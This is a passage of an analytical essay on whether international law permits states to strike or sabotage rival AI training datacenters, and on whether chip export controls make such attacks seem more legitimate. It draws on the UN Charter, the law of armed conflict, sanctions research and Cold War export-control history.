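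Whether US export controls can bind Dutch and Taiwanese companies is disputed, but even if they can, that would not give the United States a right to attack. A state that may make laws about conduct abroad still can't enforce them on another state's territory without that state's permission. The United States can fine a foreign company that has assets in America, but it may not send agents to seize chips from a warehouse in Shenzhen. Bombing the warehouse would be a much worse violation.

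China would be legally bound by a limit it had accepted. If it signed a treaty capping the size of its training clusters and then built a bigger one, the other parties could demand that it stop, suspend some of their own obligations and go to the Security Council. They still couldn't legally bomb the cluster simply because China had broken the treaty.

The draft treaties described earlier are meant to supply the missing permission. A clause on the website If Anyone Builds It, *Article XII*, claims that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence and has the parties promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. This is unusual because similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, as the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledge. A country that signed would arguably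 have consented in advance, although obligations under the UN Charter override those in any other treaty. The clause also covers countries that never signed and so have not consented.

### Self-defense against a rival close to AGI

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The only other generally accepted exception is force that the Security Council authorizes.

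Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to defend itself only after an attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers think a state may act slightly sooner, and they usually take their standard from the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response also had to be proportionate.

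A strike on a training cluster clearly fails this test. A large training run can last for months, which leaves time to protest, negotiate or prepare defenses. More fundamentally, no attack is imminent. The finished model might be used to design weapons or to run a shopping site, and its owner would still have to decide to use it against somebody. The belief that AGI will make China the dominant power would not meet the test either, because economic and political dominance are not armed attacks.

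The best legal case for striking earlier depends on a looser idea of imminence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states should consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether they will get another chance to prevent it. He was writing about armed groups such as terrorists, and the British and American governments have since adopted similar factors. Someone who wanted to attack an AI project could argue that the last chance comes before the model is finished, because a superintelligence might disarm its victims too quickly for them to respond.

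The last-chance factor only helps a government decide when to act against an attack it already has good reason to expect. This argument would be serious if the rival had announced that it would use its AI to attack and was weeks from completing the system. Without evidence of hostile intent, the same reasoning would let almost any state strike a rival whose power was growing, and China could use it to justify bombing a datacenter in Texas.

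The United States claimed a broader right in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which asserted that it could act even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. A UN panel replied two years later that a state with good evidence of a threat that isn't imminent should take the evidence to the Security Council. The ICJ has never decided whether a state may use force against an imminent attack. But in a 2005 case about Uganda's invasion of Congo, it ruled that Article 51 doesn't allow force to protect perceived security interests beyond the article's strict limits.

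After Israel's preventive strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, in which it strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and recognized that Iraq was entitled to redress. Supporters of preventive force can cite Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, which drew little protest. But Israel didn't publicly admit to that strike until 2018, so at the time it gave no legal argument for other states to accept or reject.

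A government that fears its rival will lose control of an AI would struggle to claim self-defense, because an accident isn't an attack. International law also recognizes a plea of necessity, under which a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. But according to the UN's International Law Commission, necessity can't excuse breaking the few rules that no state may set aside, known as peremptory norms, which include the ban on aggression.

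*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to act on severe AI risks without conclusive proof. This duty includes cooperating with other states, and it would help a government defend its own AI restrictions against a legal challenge, but it doesn't create a right to use force against another state. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes the law on force for neglecting peacetime, when engineers make design choices that can later lead soldiers to break the rules of war. This gap supports regulating military AI earlier, but it doesn't justify destroying it.

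Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ reasoned that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A MAIM escalation ladder that ends in airstrikes on a named rival's datacenters looks like such a threat. However, the court declined to rule on nuclear deterrence as a policy, and governments often threaten each other without legal consequences.

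### Articles 41 and 42

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can turn to force when milder measures fail. It first decides, under Article 39, whether there is a threat to the peace. Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade. If it considers that these would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed an embargo, and that November it authorized "all necessary means" unless Iraq withdrew by mid-January.

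Under the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether measures short of force are inadequate and whether to move on to force. The Council never ordered the American chip controls, so they aren't Article 41 measures, and the United States can't declare them inadequate on its behalf. A politician could easily argue that Washington had tried a chip embargo and now had to move on to force, but by that reasoning any country could create a right to use force by imposing an embargo that didn't work.

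*Internet Attacks*, an early paper on the rules for responding to network attacks, explains that the UN Security Council can act at a lower threshold than a state defending itself. The Council could in principle decide that a reckless AI project in a small country was a threat to the peace before any attack had occurred. It couldn't do this to China or the United States, because each can veto its decisions.

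A deadlock in the Security Council does not give states a right under the UN Charter to use force on their own. Even when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, they mainly argued that the Council's earlier resolutions on Iraq still authorized force, a claim most international lawyers rejected. The Council has never authorized force over AI, so a state that attacked a Chinese datacenter could not make even that argument.

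### Sabotage below the threshold of force

A cyberattack counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, uses this test, and many governments accept it. Malware would probably qualify if it wrecked a cluster's power transformers, but not if it only made a model worse. France, however, has said that an operation without physical effects could count in some cases. *Internet Attacks* also takes a broad view, claiming that the United States could respond with military force if a state badly damaged the New York Stock Exchange through a network attack.

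Sabotage that doesn't involve force can still be illegal. The ICJ's summary of the Nicaragua case lists several duties that the United States broke at the same time in 1984, including the duties not to use force, not to intervene in another state's affairs and not to violate its sovereignty. A hacker who doesn't use force might still break the other two duties.

States disagree about whether a cyber operation can be illegal just because it violates sovereignty. France says another state's cyberattack on its systems can be illegal on that ground alone. Germany agrees in principle but exempts negligible effects. Britain says there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, and in 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer said state practice didn't support a general ban on operating in foreign networks without consent. Almost any state interference with a training run would be illegal on the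 French view, but on the British view it would be illegal only if it broke some other rule.

That rule would usually be non-intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another over matters each may decide for itself, such as economic policy. On a narrow reading, sabotage that engineers mistake for a software bug is not coercion, because it does not press their government to change its policy. If the saboteur sends a message to stop building superintelligence, the coercion is obvious. Sabotage that would deter a rival is therefore easier to condemn than a deniable operation that would not. Britain now reads coercion more broadly, to include depriving a state of control over its own affairs, which could cover both kinds of sabotage.

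A state may also do something normally illegal as a countermeasure, to make another state stop breaking an obligation it owes the first state. The countermeasure must be proportionate and can't involve force. The injured state should usually demand compliance first, although Britain and the United States say this isn't always required for cyber operations.

Washington couldn't use this rule to justify sabotage over smuggled chips, because China breaks no obligation by evading the controls. It would have a better case if Chinese government hackers stole an American laboratory's best model, as in *AI 2027*, because it could claim that China had violated American sovereignty. But international law has no general ban on espionage. The United States has also avoided accepting a broad sovereignty rule, perhaps to keep its own freedom to hack, so it would have trouble holding China to one.

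Germany and the Netherlands say that necessity can excuse some cyber operations even if the target state has done nothing wrong. This may be the most promising legal argument for a state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI, since the rival need not have launched an armed attack or broken a treaty. The state carrying out the sabotage would have to show that the peril was grave and imminent and that nothing else would avert it, which would be very difficult if the model were still in training.

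### When a datacenter is a lawful target in war

The law of armed conflict binds both sides once states are fighting, whichever side started the war. A first strike on a training cluster would start an armed conflict, so the attacker would have to obey these rules as well as the UN Charter.

Attackers may target only military objectives. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. China has joined the protocol, and the United States accepts the definition although it hasn't joined. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) argues that a commercial datacenter supporting military AI may qualify as a military objective in some circumstances.

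Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to the sites that Iran hit in March 2026. A datacenter would be a lawful target only if a military were using that particular site, or were almost certain to use it later. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon wouldn't be enough. Storing military intelligence or running a targeting system at the site would count as use, but having trained a military model there before it was deployed would not.

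International law makes it hard to justify attacking a training cluster because of the model it is producing. Until the owner has a definite military use for the model, the cluster is probably civilian, however frightening the model may be. Once training is over and the model runs elsewhere, the past training no longer makes the cluster a lawful target. A strike would be easiest to justify while the cluster was training a system that the armed forces were about to use. The United States might claim a longer period, since it also counts objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort as military targets, but many other states and lawyers reject that view.

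There is no public evidence that any military was using the Amazon sites. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck them "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but an attacker has to establish that before it fires. According to Just Security, the prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian. The article reaches no final verdict on the strikes because too few facts are public. The researcher Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that Amazon's site was very likely purely civilian and so unlawful to attack. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. It adds that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran on March 5, and that those strikes also risked being indiscriminate.

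Many cloud datacenters could serve both civilians and soldiers. According to Just Security, most lawyers think that military use of part of such a building makes the whole building a military objective. The attacker must then compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage and call off the strike if the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel leave the building's civilian servers out of this comparison, while the International Committee of the Red Cross includes them. On both views, the attacker has to count people it expects to kill, including patients who might die because a hospital lost its systems, but not inconveniences such as a day without a banking app.

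Moffet and Travers are stricter. They argue that a missile can't hit only the military servers in a shared building, so the attack may be indiscriminate even if those servers are a legitimate target.

Backups make an attack harder to justify, though *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that they don't affect whether a site is a military objective. Just Security agrees that destroying one of several sites can still bring a definite advantage, but gives that advantage less weight against civilian harm. The short delays calculated earlier would therefore count against a strike on a training cluster, because a setback of a few weeks can't justify many civilian deaths. If a cluster that only trains models is a military objective, it is easier to attack lawfully than a commercial cloud site because it probably doesn't hold hospital records.

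Governments also have to protect their own civilians from attacks where feasible. Moffet and Travers think this obliges governments to keep military computing in separate buildings, just as they shouldn't put a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea has a dedicated defense datacenter, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Israel says that commercial clouds give it computing power it couldn't get from state-owned datacenters alone. The digital-rights group SMEX wants datacenters not to count as lawful targets, but it also asks governments and companies to take precautions to keep datacenters from becoming targets. Separation would make it easier for an enemy to see which datacenters it may lawfully bomb, but would also give it less excuse for hitting the others.

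A military can also rent computing in a country that isn't part of the war. UNIDIR warns that attackers may then feel compelled to strike far from the fighting. If the Chinese army rented chips in Malaysia, bombing them would be a use of force against Malaysia, whose government might not know who the customer was.

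## Whether chip controls make attacks seem more legitimate

Chip export controls could change how legitimate it seems to bomb a training cluster, even though they give no legal right to do so. Legitimacy here means that officials, publics and other states accept an attack as justified, or at least as something a responsible government might do. An illegal attack can still seem legitimate to many people. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's permission, and an independent international commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate".

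### How to recognize a change in legitimacy

When chip controls fail, the rival ends up with more chips, which makes an attack more tempting. That alone doesn't make it more acceptable, because a government can want to do something it knows almost everyone would condemn. The right comparison is between controls that failed and no controls at all, since the rival gets the chips either way and the danger is about the same. If people accept an attack more readily after controls have failed than if nobody had tried them, the controls have made attacking seem more legitimate.

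Nobody can test directly on real governments whether chip controls make attacks seem more legitimate, but there could be indirect signs. A defense ministry might ask for money to plan strikes on datacenters, or a president might keep an adviser who had publicly called for them. Surveys could show a shift in how voters view such strikes. Other states could offer bases, stay silent or punish the attacker. These groups often disagree. For example, most Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began in 2003, while France and Germany opposed it.

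Chip controls could make attacks on a rival's datacenters seem more legitimate in four ways. They label the rival's compute a security threat. They commit a government to keeping the rival behind in AI, an aim that remains when the controls stop working. They let leaders claim that they tried milder measures first. And they may lead the target to expect force and prepare for it, which can make force seem normal to both sides.

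There are also reasons to doubt that chip controls make attacks seem more legitimate. Controls may relieve the pressure to attack, and many of their supporters don't want a war. A government that sells restricted chips for revenue is less convincing when it describes them as a grave danger. Support for controls and support for attacks may also both come from a belief that AGI will be decisive, rather than one leading to the other.

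### One belief behind both policies

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American policy rests on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that nobody could overcome. Its author, a critic of the controls who has also written with Graylin, expects that as companies get close to AGI, uncertainty about who is ahead will make governments consider cyber or kinetic attacks on the datacenters that train the best models. He blames the controls for part of this danger, but people who believe the first country to reach AGI will gain such a lead might consider an attack even if Washington had never restricted chip exports.

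A made-up example shows how misleading the resulting pattern could be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 officials believe AGI will be decisive. Of these believers, 90 percent support chip controls, compared with 50 percent of the other officials. Suppose also that 40 percent of believers and 4 percent of the others would consider an attack, whatever they think of the controls.

| Illustrative officials | Total | Support controls | Supporters who would consider an attack | Oppose controls | Opponents who would consider an attack |
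|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe AGI will be decisive | 300 | 270 | 108 | 30 | 12 |
| Don't believe it | 700 | 350 | 14 | 350 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 122 (20%) | 380 | 26 (7%) |

Supporters of controls are nearly three times as likely as opponents to consider an attack, even though the controls haven't changed anyone's mind. So finding that the same people, or the same think tank, favor both restricting chips and planning for strikes isn't enough to show that controls make attacks seem more legitimate.

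### Do sanctions lead to armed disputes?

Political scientists have struggled with a similar problem in studying economic sanctions. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) analyzed sanctions from 1948 to 1998 and found that military force becomes significantly more likely after a country imposes sanctions, especially when that country is a democracy.

In his doctoral dissertation, *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) criticizes Lektzian and Sprecher's explanation. They argue that elected leaders want sanctions that cost their own voters little, which the target may take as a sign of weak resolve. But leaders who have publicly challenged another country look weak if they back down, so they may feel they have to use force when the target refuses to give in. Venteicher objects that targets know every government tries to keep its own costs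 down, so they have little reason to see low-cost sanctions as weakness. He also objects that Lektzian and Sprecher leave out the threats that usually come before sanctions.

Neither side of this argument has much to do with legitimacy, because a president may bomb a country to avoid looking weak without thinking the bombing is any easier to justify.

"Significantly" here is a statistical term. It means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but the effect could still be small. If two countries had a 1 percent chance of an armed dispute in a given year and sanctions tripled it, the chance would still be only 3 percent. The usual unit in this field, the militarized interstate dispute, also includes milder acts than the word "force" suggests, such as threats and displays of force. Sending warships past a rival's coast could count, so a higher risk of such disputes is weak evidence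 about the risk of an airstrike on a datacenter.

Venteicher's own results are consistent with Lektzian and Sprecher's. He found that sanctions between two countries in one year made violence between them more likely in the next. He models a dispute as moving from a threat of sanctions to sanctions and then to force. At each step, a government that hasn't got what it wants goes further only if it cares enough about the issue.

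The pattern was strong after 1990 but didn't fit the 1970s and 1980s well. Venteicher links the change to the end of the Cold War, after which governments used sanctions much more often and frequently combined them with military pressure. The contest over AI chips resembles both periods. The United States now uses economic restrictions constantly, but its main target is a nuclear-armed great power, as it was in the 1970s and 1980s.

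Some earlier work found the opposite. Venteicher reports that Morgan and Schwebach (1997) found that sanctions made armed conflict slightly less likely, though the result was too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.16, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in six). A large difference in military power between the two countries reduced conflict much more reliably. Another political scientist, Daniel Drezner, also concluded in 2003 that economic pressure and violence were negatively related.

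These disagreements are partly due to selection, because governments don't impose sanctions at random. Targets that care little about an issue tend to give in when threatened. Venteicher cites Drezner's finding that American threats between 1975 and 1994 got results in 56 percent of trade disputes and 92 percent of environmental ones. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on stubborn opponents, and disputes with them are more likely to turn violent with or without sanctions.

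Expected conflict is another source of selection. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argues that countries that expect frequent conflict with each other are readier to use sanctions. If so, the expectation could produce both the sanctions and the later fighting. Attacks can also lead to sanctions, since governments often impose them on a country that has already attacked someone. In the conference paper *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, Di Lonardo and Tyson call these selection problems an "insurmountable challenge". That may be too pessimistic, but a statistical link between sanctions and force is weak evidence that one causes the other.

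One of these selection problems doesn't apply to chip controls. Washington didn't name a policy that Beijing could change to get the chips back, so China never had a chance to give in to a threat. The other problem probably does apply, because the United States imposed the controls on a country it thought it might have to fight, particularly over Taiwan. If a war follows, the danger it already saw would explain the war at least as well as the controls would. Lektzian and Sprecher's explanation also fits chip controls poorly, because it depends on the target refusing a demand, and the United States didn't make one.

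*Sanctioning violence* (Peterson and Drury, 2011) comes closer to testing legitimacy. In data from 1914 to 2000, Peterson and Drury found that sanctions by one country make *other* countries more likely to start armed disputes with the target. They think this happens because sanctions weaken the prohibition on using violence against the target. A country that had no part in the sanctions didn't stake its reputation on them, so it doesn't need to attack to avoid looking weak.

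But there are other explanations for a link between sanctions and attacks. According to *Sanctions, Aid, and Conflict*, a set of university course notes, the argument is that sanctions both signal condemnation and make the target poorer, and therefore a more attractive victim. The second effect has nothing to do with legitimacy. A country that invades its neighbor may also draw both sanctions and armed attacks because of the invasion. Chip controls convey less condemnation than most sanctions, because they don't accuse China of breaking a rule. The Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands as joining unwillingly, so the controls hardly express a shared judgment that China deserves punishment.

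### Controls as an alternative to war

McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that sanctions can prevent wars. A country that expects to become much weaker than its rival has a motive to fight now, and sanctions that slow the rival's rise may remove that motive. Because they study sanctions that contain a rival's military strength, their theory fits chip controls better than theories of sanctions meant to change a rival's behavior.

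Suppose American leaders measure their influence on a scale of 100. They expect to lose 50 points if China gets all the chips it wants, and they think a war that prevented this would harm them as much as losing 40, so they would be tempted to attack. If controls reduce the expected loss to 20 points, war no longer looks worthwhile. If the controls then fail, the expected loss goes back to 50 and the temptation returns, but it is no stronger than it would have been without controls. On this account, the controls lowered the risk of war while they worked.

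If leaders expect the controls to fail soon, for example because smuggling and domestic production will end China's chip shortage in two years, they might prefer to attack while the controls still keep China weak, since an attack would work less well later. The risk of an attack could therefore be higher just before the controls fail than long afterward.

The strength of the restrictions matters too. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* says the theory predicts that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or very destructive ones can raise it. If sanctions cripple the target, the country that imposed them gains so much that it can't credibly promise to lift them, and the target may decide to fight before it gets weaker. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941 after the United States cut off their oil.

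McCormack and Pascoe use Russia in 2014 as their example. According to the course notes, they think Western sanctions didn't make Russia give up Crimea but did keep it from trying to take Kyiv. Eight years later, Russian troops tried to take Kyiv. The sanctions may have postponed the attack, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that any relief can be temporary. The theory also explains little about illegitimate attacks that leaders never seriously consider. It explains when a government would want to strike a rival, and assumes that the government will strike if it expects to be better off.

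### Forty-four years of CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the longest-running example of technology controls that were partly evaded. From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on which weapons, nuclear materials and advanced civilian goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. No treaty required them to take part. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, and any member could block another's request for an exception.

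Denying a rival computers made more sense in the early decades of semiconductors than it does now. Chatham House points out that a country's computing power then depended almost entirely on its hardware, so better software couldn't make up for missing machines. The Soviet Union still got the technology, though usually late. Its engineers copied IBM mainframes, and the KGB bought restricted equipment through front companies, which made the CIA's Farewell sabotage possible.

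The worst known leak came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines. The machines could shape quieter propellers, and American officials said this made Soviet submarines harder to find. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress later barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for several years. So Americans were angry mostly at the companies that sold the machines, and there was no serious campaign to bomb the shipyard that used them.

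Some American officials favored attacking the Soviet Union early in the CoCom period, before anyone could say that its export controls had failed. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to "compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. A week later, the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its Air War College, after a newspaper quoted him saying he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Both men were reacting to the Soviet bomb and the Korean War. Their treatment is good evidence that preventive attack had little legitimacy in Washington at the time, and four decades of leaks in CoCom's controls never led to such an attack.

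This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb before CoCom began. Fear of retaliation could explain American restraint, regardless of whether an attack seemed legitimate. China is a better test because it had no nuclear weapons when Lyndon Johnson's advisers discussed attacking its nuclear sites in 1964. The United States had banned nearly all trade with China since 1950, but the advisers decided against an attack, and nobody seems to have treated the failed embargo as a reason for one.

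Iraq and Iran are counterexamples, since both faced years of sanctions and export restrictions before the United States attacked them. Neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The combined record fits the view that a target's ability to retaliate matters more than whether the attacker had first tried to deny it technology. But some American officials think chips could decide the whole contest, which few people in the Cold War believed about most of the goods CoCom restricted, such as milling machines.

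### Compute as a security threat

Export controls turn chips from a commercial product into a national security matter. The Cairo Review traces this change to research on preventing the misuse of advanced AI, much of it from 2021 and 2022. Researchers noticed that governments could restrict AI by restricting compute. The policy then focused on China, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to American security in a fall 2022 speech. The first chip controls followed that October.

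Describing AI chips as strategic hardware that China must not have could make an attack on a datacenter easier to justify. Voters who think of a datacenter as a place that stores photographs would find it absurd to bomb one, but they may find it less absurd after hearing that description for years. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times makes a similar argument, warning that the global digital order will collapse once governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat".

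The best public evidence on whether a threat makes people more accepting comes from a Gallup poll about AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing such weapons and 39 percent supported it, but support rose when respondents were told that another country was developing them. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The poll suggests that people accept things they dislike if a rival is already doing them, though building a weapon to keep up with a rival is a much smaller step than destroying the rival's factory.

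No published survey or experiment seems to have asked whether people would support an attack on AI datacenters, or whether the failure of chip controls would change their answer. Related work shows that researchers could test this. In a study published in 2013, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States about striking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied how they described the country. People were less willing to strike a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy, so facts besides the size of the danger affected how they judged a preventive attack.

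A similar experiment on chips could tell all participants that a rival will finish a dangerous AI system within six months. One group would hear that the United States had never restricted the rival's access to chips, and the other that it had tried and failed. Both groups would need the same description of the rival's computing power, because otherwise people might infer that a country that had beaten the controls was more capable. The difference in support for an attack would then directly measure the effect of failed controls on its perceived legitimacy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group.

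Without such an experiment, the best guess is that the threat label has a real but fairly small influence. American export controls also cover night-vision equipment, machine tools and carbon fiber, and hardly anyone thinks the foreign factories that make them are fair targets. Officials who fear that AGI will be decisive would see compute as a threat with or without a Commerce Department rule. The label probably has the most influence on people with no firm opinion about AI, who are unlikely to be the first to propose an attack.

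### An aim that outlives the tool

Harithas, writing for CSIS, says the controls are about AI and "not primarily about semiconductors themselves". If that is right, a government that fails to keep chips out of China still has a reason to slow Chinese AI. Officials have announced the aim, Congress has voted money for it, and careers depend on it. Officials may look for another way to achieve it, and sabotage is one possibility.

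American policy since 2022 strongly supports the first half of this argument, because Washington has kept its aim despite every leak in the controls so far. But it has responded to each failure with another rule, and it has many left to try. Chatham House suggests combining compute thresholds with limits on who can use advanced models through the cloud and what they can ask them to do. It argues that a rival would find it much harder to get around all of these than to smuggle chips. While such options remain, Washington doesn't have to choose between more force and giving up.

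Many supporters of chip controls hope for an outcome that doesn't involve attacking datacenters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the controls' most prominent defenders, proposed in a 2024 essay that democracies use their lead in AI to isolate their adversaries until, in words The Cairo Review quotes, they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". His plan relies on military superiority as well as the promise of shared benefits, but he wants the controls to lead to a deal, and he doesn't suggest bombing a datacenter if China refuses it. Most lawmakers who back the controls say nothing about force either way. Their silence is weaker evidence of opposition to attacks than an explicit rejection would be, because few of them have had to say what they would do if the controls failed.

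Schmidt's case tests the theory because he helped write the best-known proposal for sabotage and also has doubts about the controls. The Cairo Review says he "basically admits" they have failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives sabotage and controls different targets, whereas he might be expected to offer sabotage as the replacement if the aim simply moved from one tool to the next.

The controls create a lasting commitment, but so far it has led mainly to more regulation. This could change if Washington ran out of plausible rules to add while fear of Chinese AI kept growing. Even then, the commitment would do more to explain why officials wanted an attack than to give anyone else a reason to accept it.

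### The claim to have tried milder means

Leaders who go to war often say they had no choice because everything else had failed. Venteicher notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, it was unclear whether American and UN officials expected sanctions to force Iraq out of Kuwait or wanted them partly to justify the invasion. In March 2003, President George W. Bush told Americans that their country had spent more than a decade on "patient and honorable efforts" to disarm Iraq peacefully. Most Americans supported the war that followed.

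The two wars also show that the failure of milder measures persuades other states to accept force mainly when they already agree that the target has done something wrong. Many governments accepted force when the 1990 embargo failed because Iraq had invaded a neighbor and the Security Council had imposed the embargo. In 2003, much of the world rejected the invasion even though it had watched the same sanctions fail.

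China hasn't done anything comparable by building datacenters. An American president would also have trouble showing that Washington had seriously tried to keep chips out of China. Chatham House calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", since Trump was allowing H200 sales with a 25 percent tariff while Congress was trying to tighten the controls. At that rate, the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 would bring in about $600 million. A government that thought these chips might lead to its permanent defeat would be very foolish to allow their sale in return for that revenue.

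The administration defends these sales by saying they strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That defense is reasonable if AI is an important industry, but it would be much less convincing if the government later claimed it had to start a war because AI was so dangerous. A new president could blame the previous one, but foreign governments would still remember the sales.

A leader would also have to explain what "failed" means. McCormack and Pascoe warn against judging sanctions by comparing a country with what it was before, because the sanctions may only have been meant to keep things from getting worse. The better comparison is with how strong the country would have become without them. By that standard, the controls could be working even if Chinese AI improved every year. A president who cited a new Chinese model as proof that milder means were exhausted would be assuming that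 Chinese AI would have been about as strong without the controls, which is hard to show.

The claim to have tried everything is still the most likely of the four effects to appear in a president's speech. It is easy to understand, and few voters know how many chips Washington licensed, so it might well increase domestic acceptance of an attack. It would be weak abroad, especially while the incident channel and AI dialogue with China remained open. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels in the same list as its exercise on intervention, so even under its recommendations, diplomacy would not have been exhausted before an intervention.

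### A target that expects force

If Chinese leaders think the United States is determined to hold China back by any means, they may also treat each new restriction as preparation for something worse. In an extreme case, North Korea announced in 2009 that it would regard sanctions over its rocket launch as a "declaration of war". China has never said this about chip controls, but the CNAS report prompted some Chinese commentators to connect technology policy with war.

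Global Times made the connection most directly, claiming in an editorial that American efforts to hold back Chinese technology had turned from a dispute about rules into "fantasies of force". It called the threat of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also stressed that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later ran policy on the region at the White House, and that Stokes had worked there too. It warned that such ideas could become official policy when their supporters returned to government.

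Guancha (2026), a nationalist Chinese news site, was slightly more careful. It acknowledged that a think-tank report isn't a government decision, but wrote that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who said that attacking datacenters because of how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His reaction suggests that the idea was far from accepted in the United States either.

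The strongest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, on the social network Weibo. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that he wanted China to treat a strike on its datacenters as a declaration of war. He proposed hitting American bases and datacenters in the Asia-Pacific first, and then targets in the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, which he estimated would cost only a few hundred million yuan each. Hu also repeated an older demand that China increase its ready nuclear warheads to more than 1,000 as soon as possible, before the Pentagon's forecast date of 2030. He argued that a firmer attitude and better preparations by China would make war between the two countries less likely.

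Hu speaks for himself, though he is influential and the authorities let him publish. No Chinese ministry seems to have responded publicly to the CNAS report. The closest official statement is about a different subject. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about accounts that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automatically searching Chinese power grids and other networks for weaknesses to exploit in a war. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of having planted cyber tools in China's critical infrastructure even before it used AI, and promised to protect Chinese networks "with all measures necessary".

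The Commerce Ministry came closer to addressing the chip controls a few days after the CNAS report appeared in the news, when it accused Washington of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But the ministry was responding to American complaints about distillation, and it didn't mention strikes. Officially, Beijing treats American restrictions as an attempt to dominate technology and American hacking as a security threat, but it doesn't present either as a step toward bombing.

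These reactions show that open talk of strikes makes some Chinese commentators call for military preparations. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of export controls, because Hu and Global Times were responding to a report about missiles. China was also expanding its nuclear arsenal years before the report, for reasons that had little to do with datacenters. The controls may still have affected how people read the report, since a Chinese reader who already believed that Washington wanted to keep China weak would more readily believe that Washington might bomb a datacenter.

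A country that expects to be attacked can also attack first. The Cairo Review raises the possibility that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there. China could think such an attack necessary without considering it legitimate. So expecting force probably increases the danger of war more than the acceptance of it. Chinese preparations could even make an American attack less acceptable in Washington, since Hu's missiles would make it more dangerous.

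Hu put American datacenters on his list of targets for retaliation, and TechRadar, a Western technology site, asked whether China would then be justified in bombing them to protect itself. China could use an American argument for striking Chinese training clusters equally well to justify striking American ones, and the United States has more of its AI industry in such buildings than China does.
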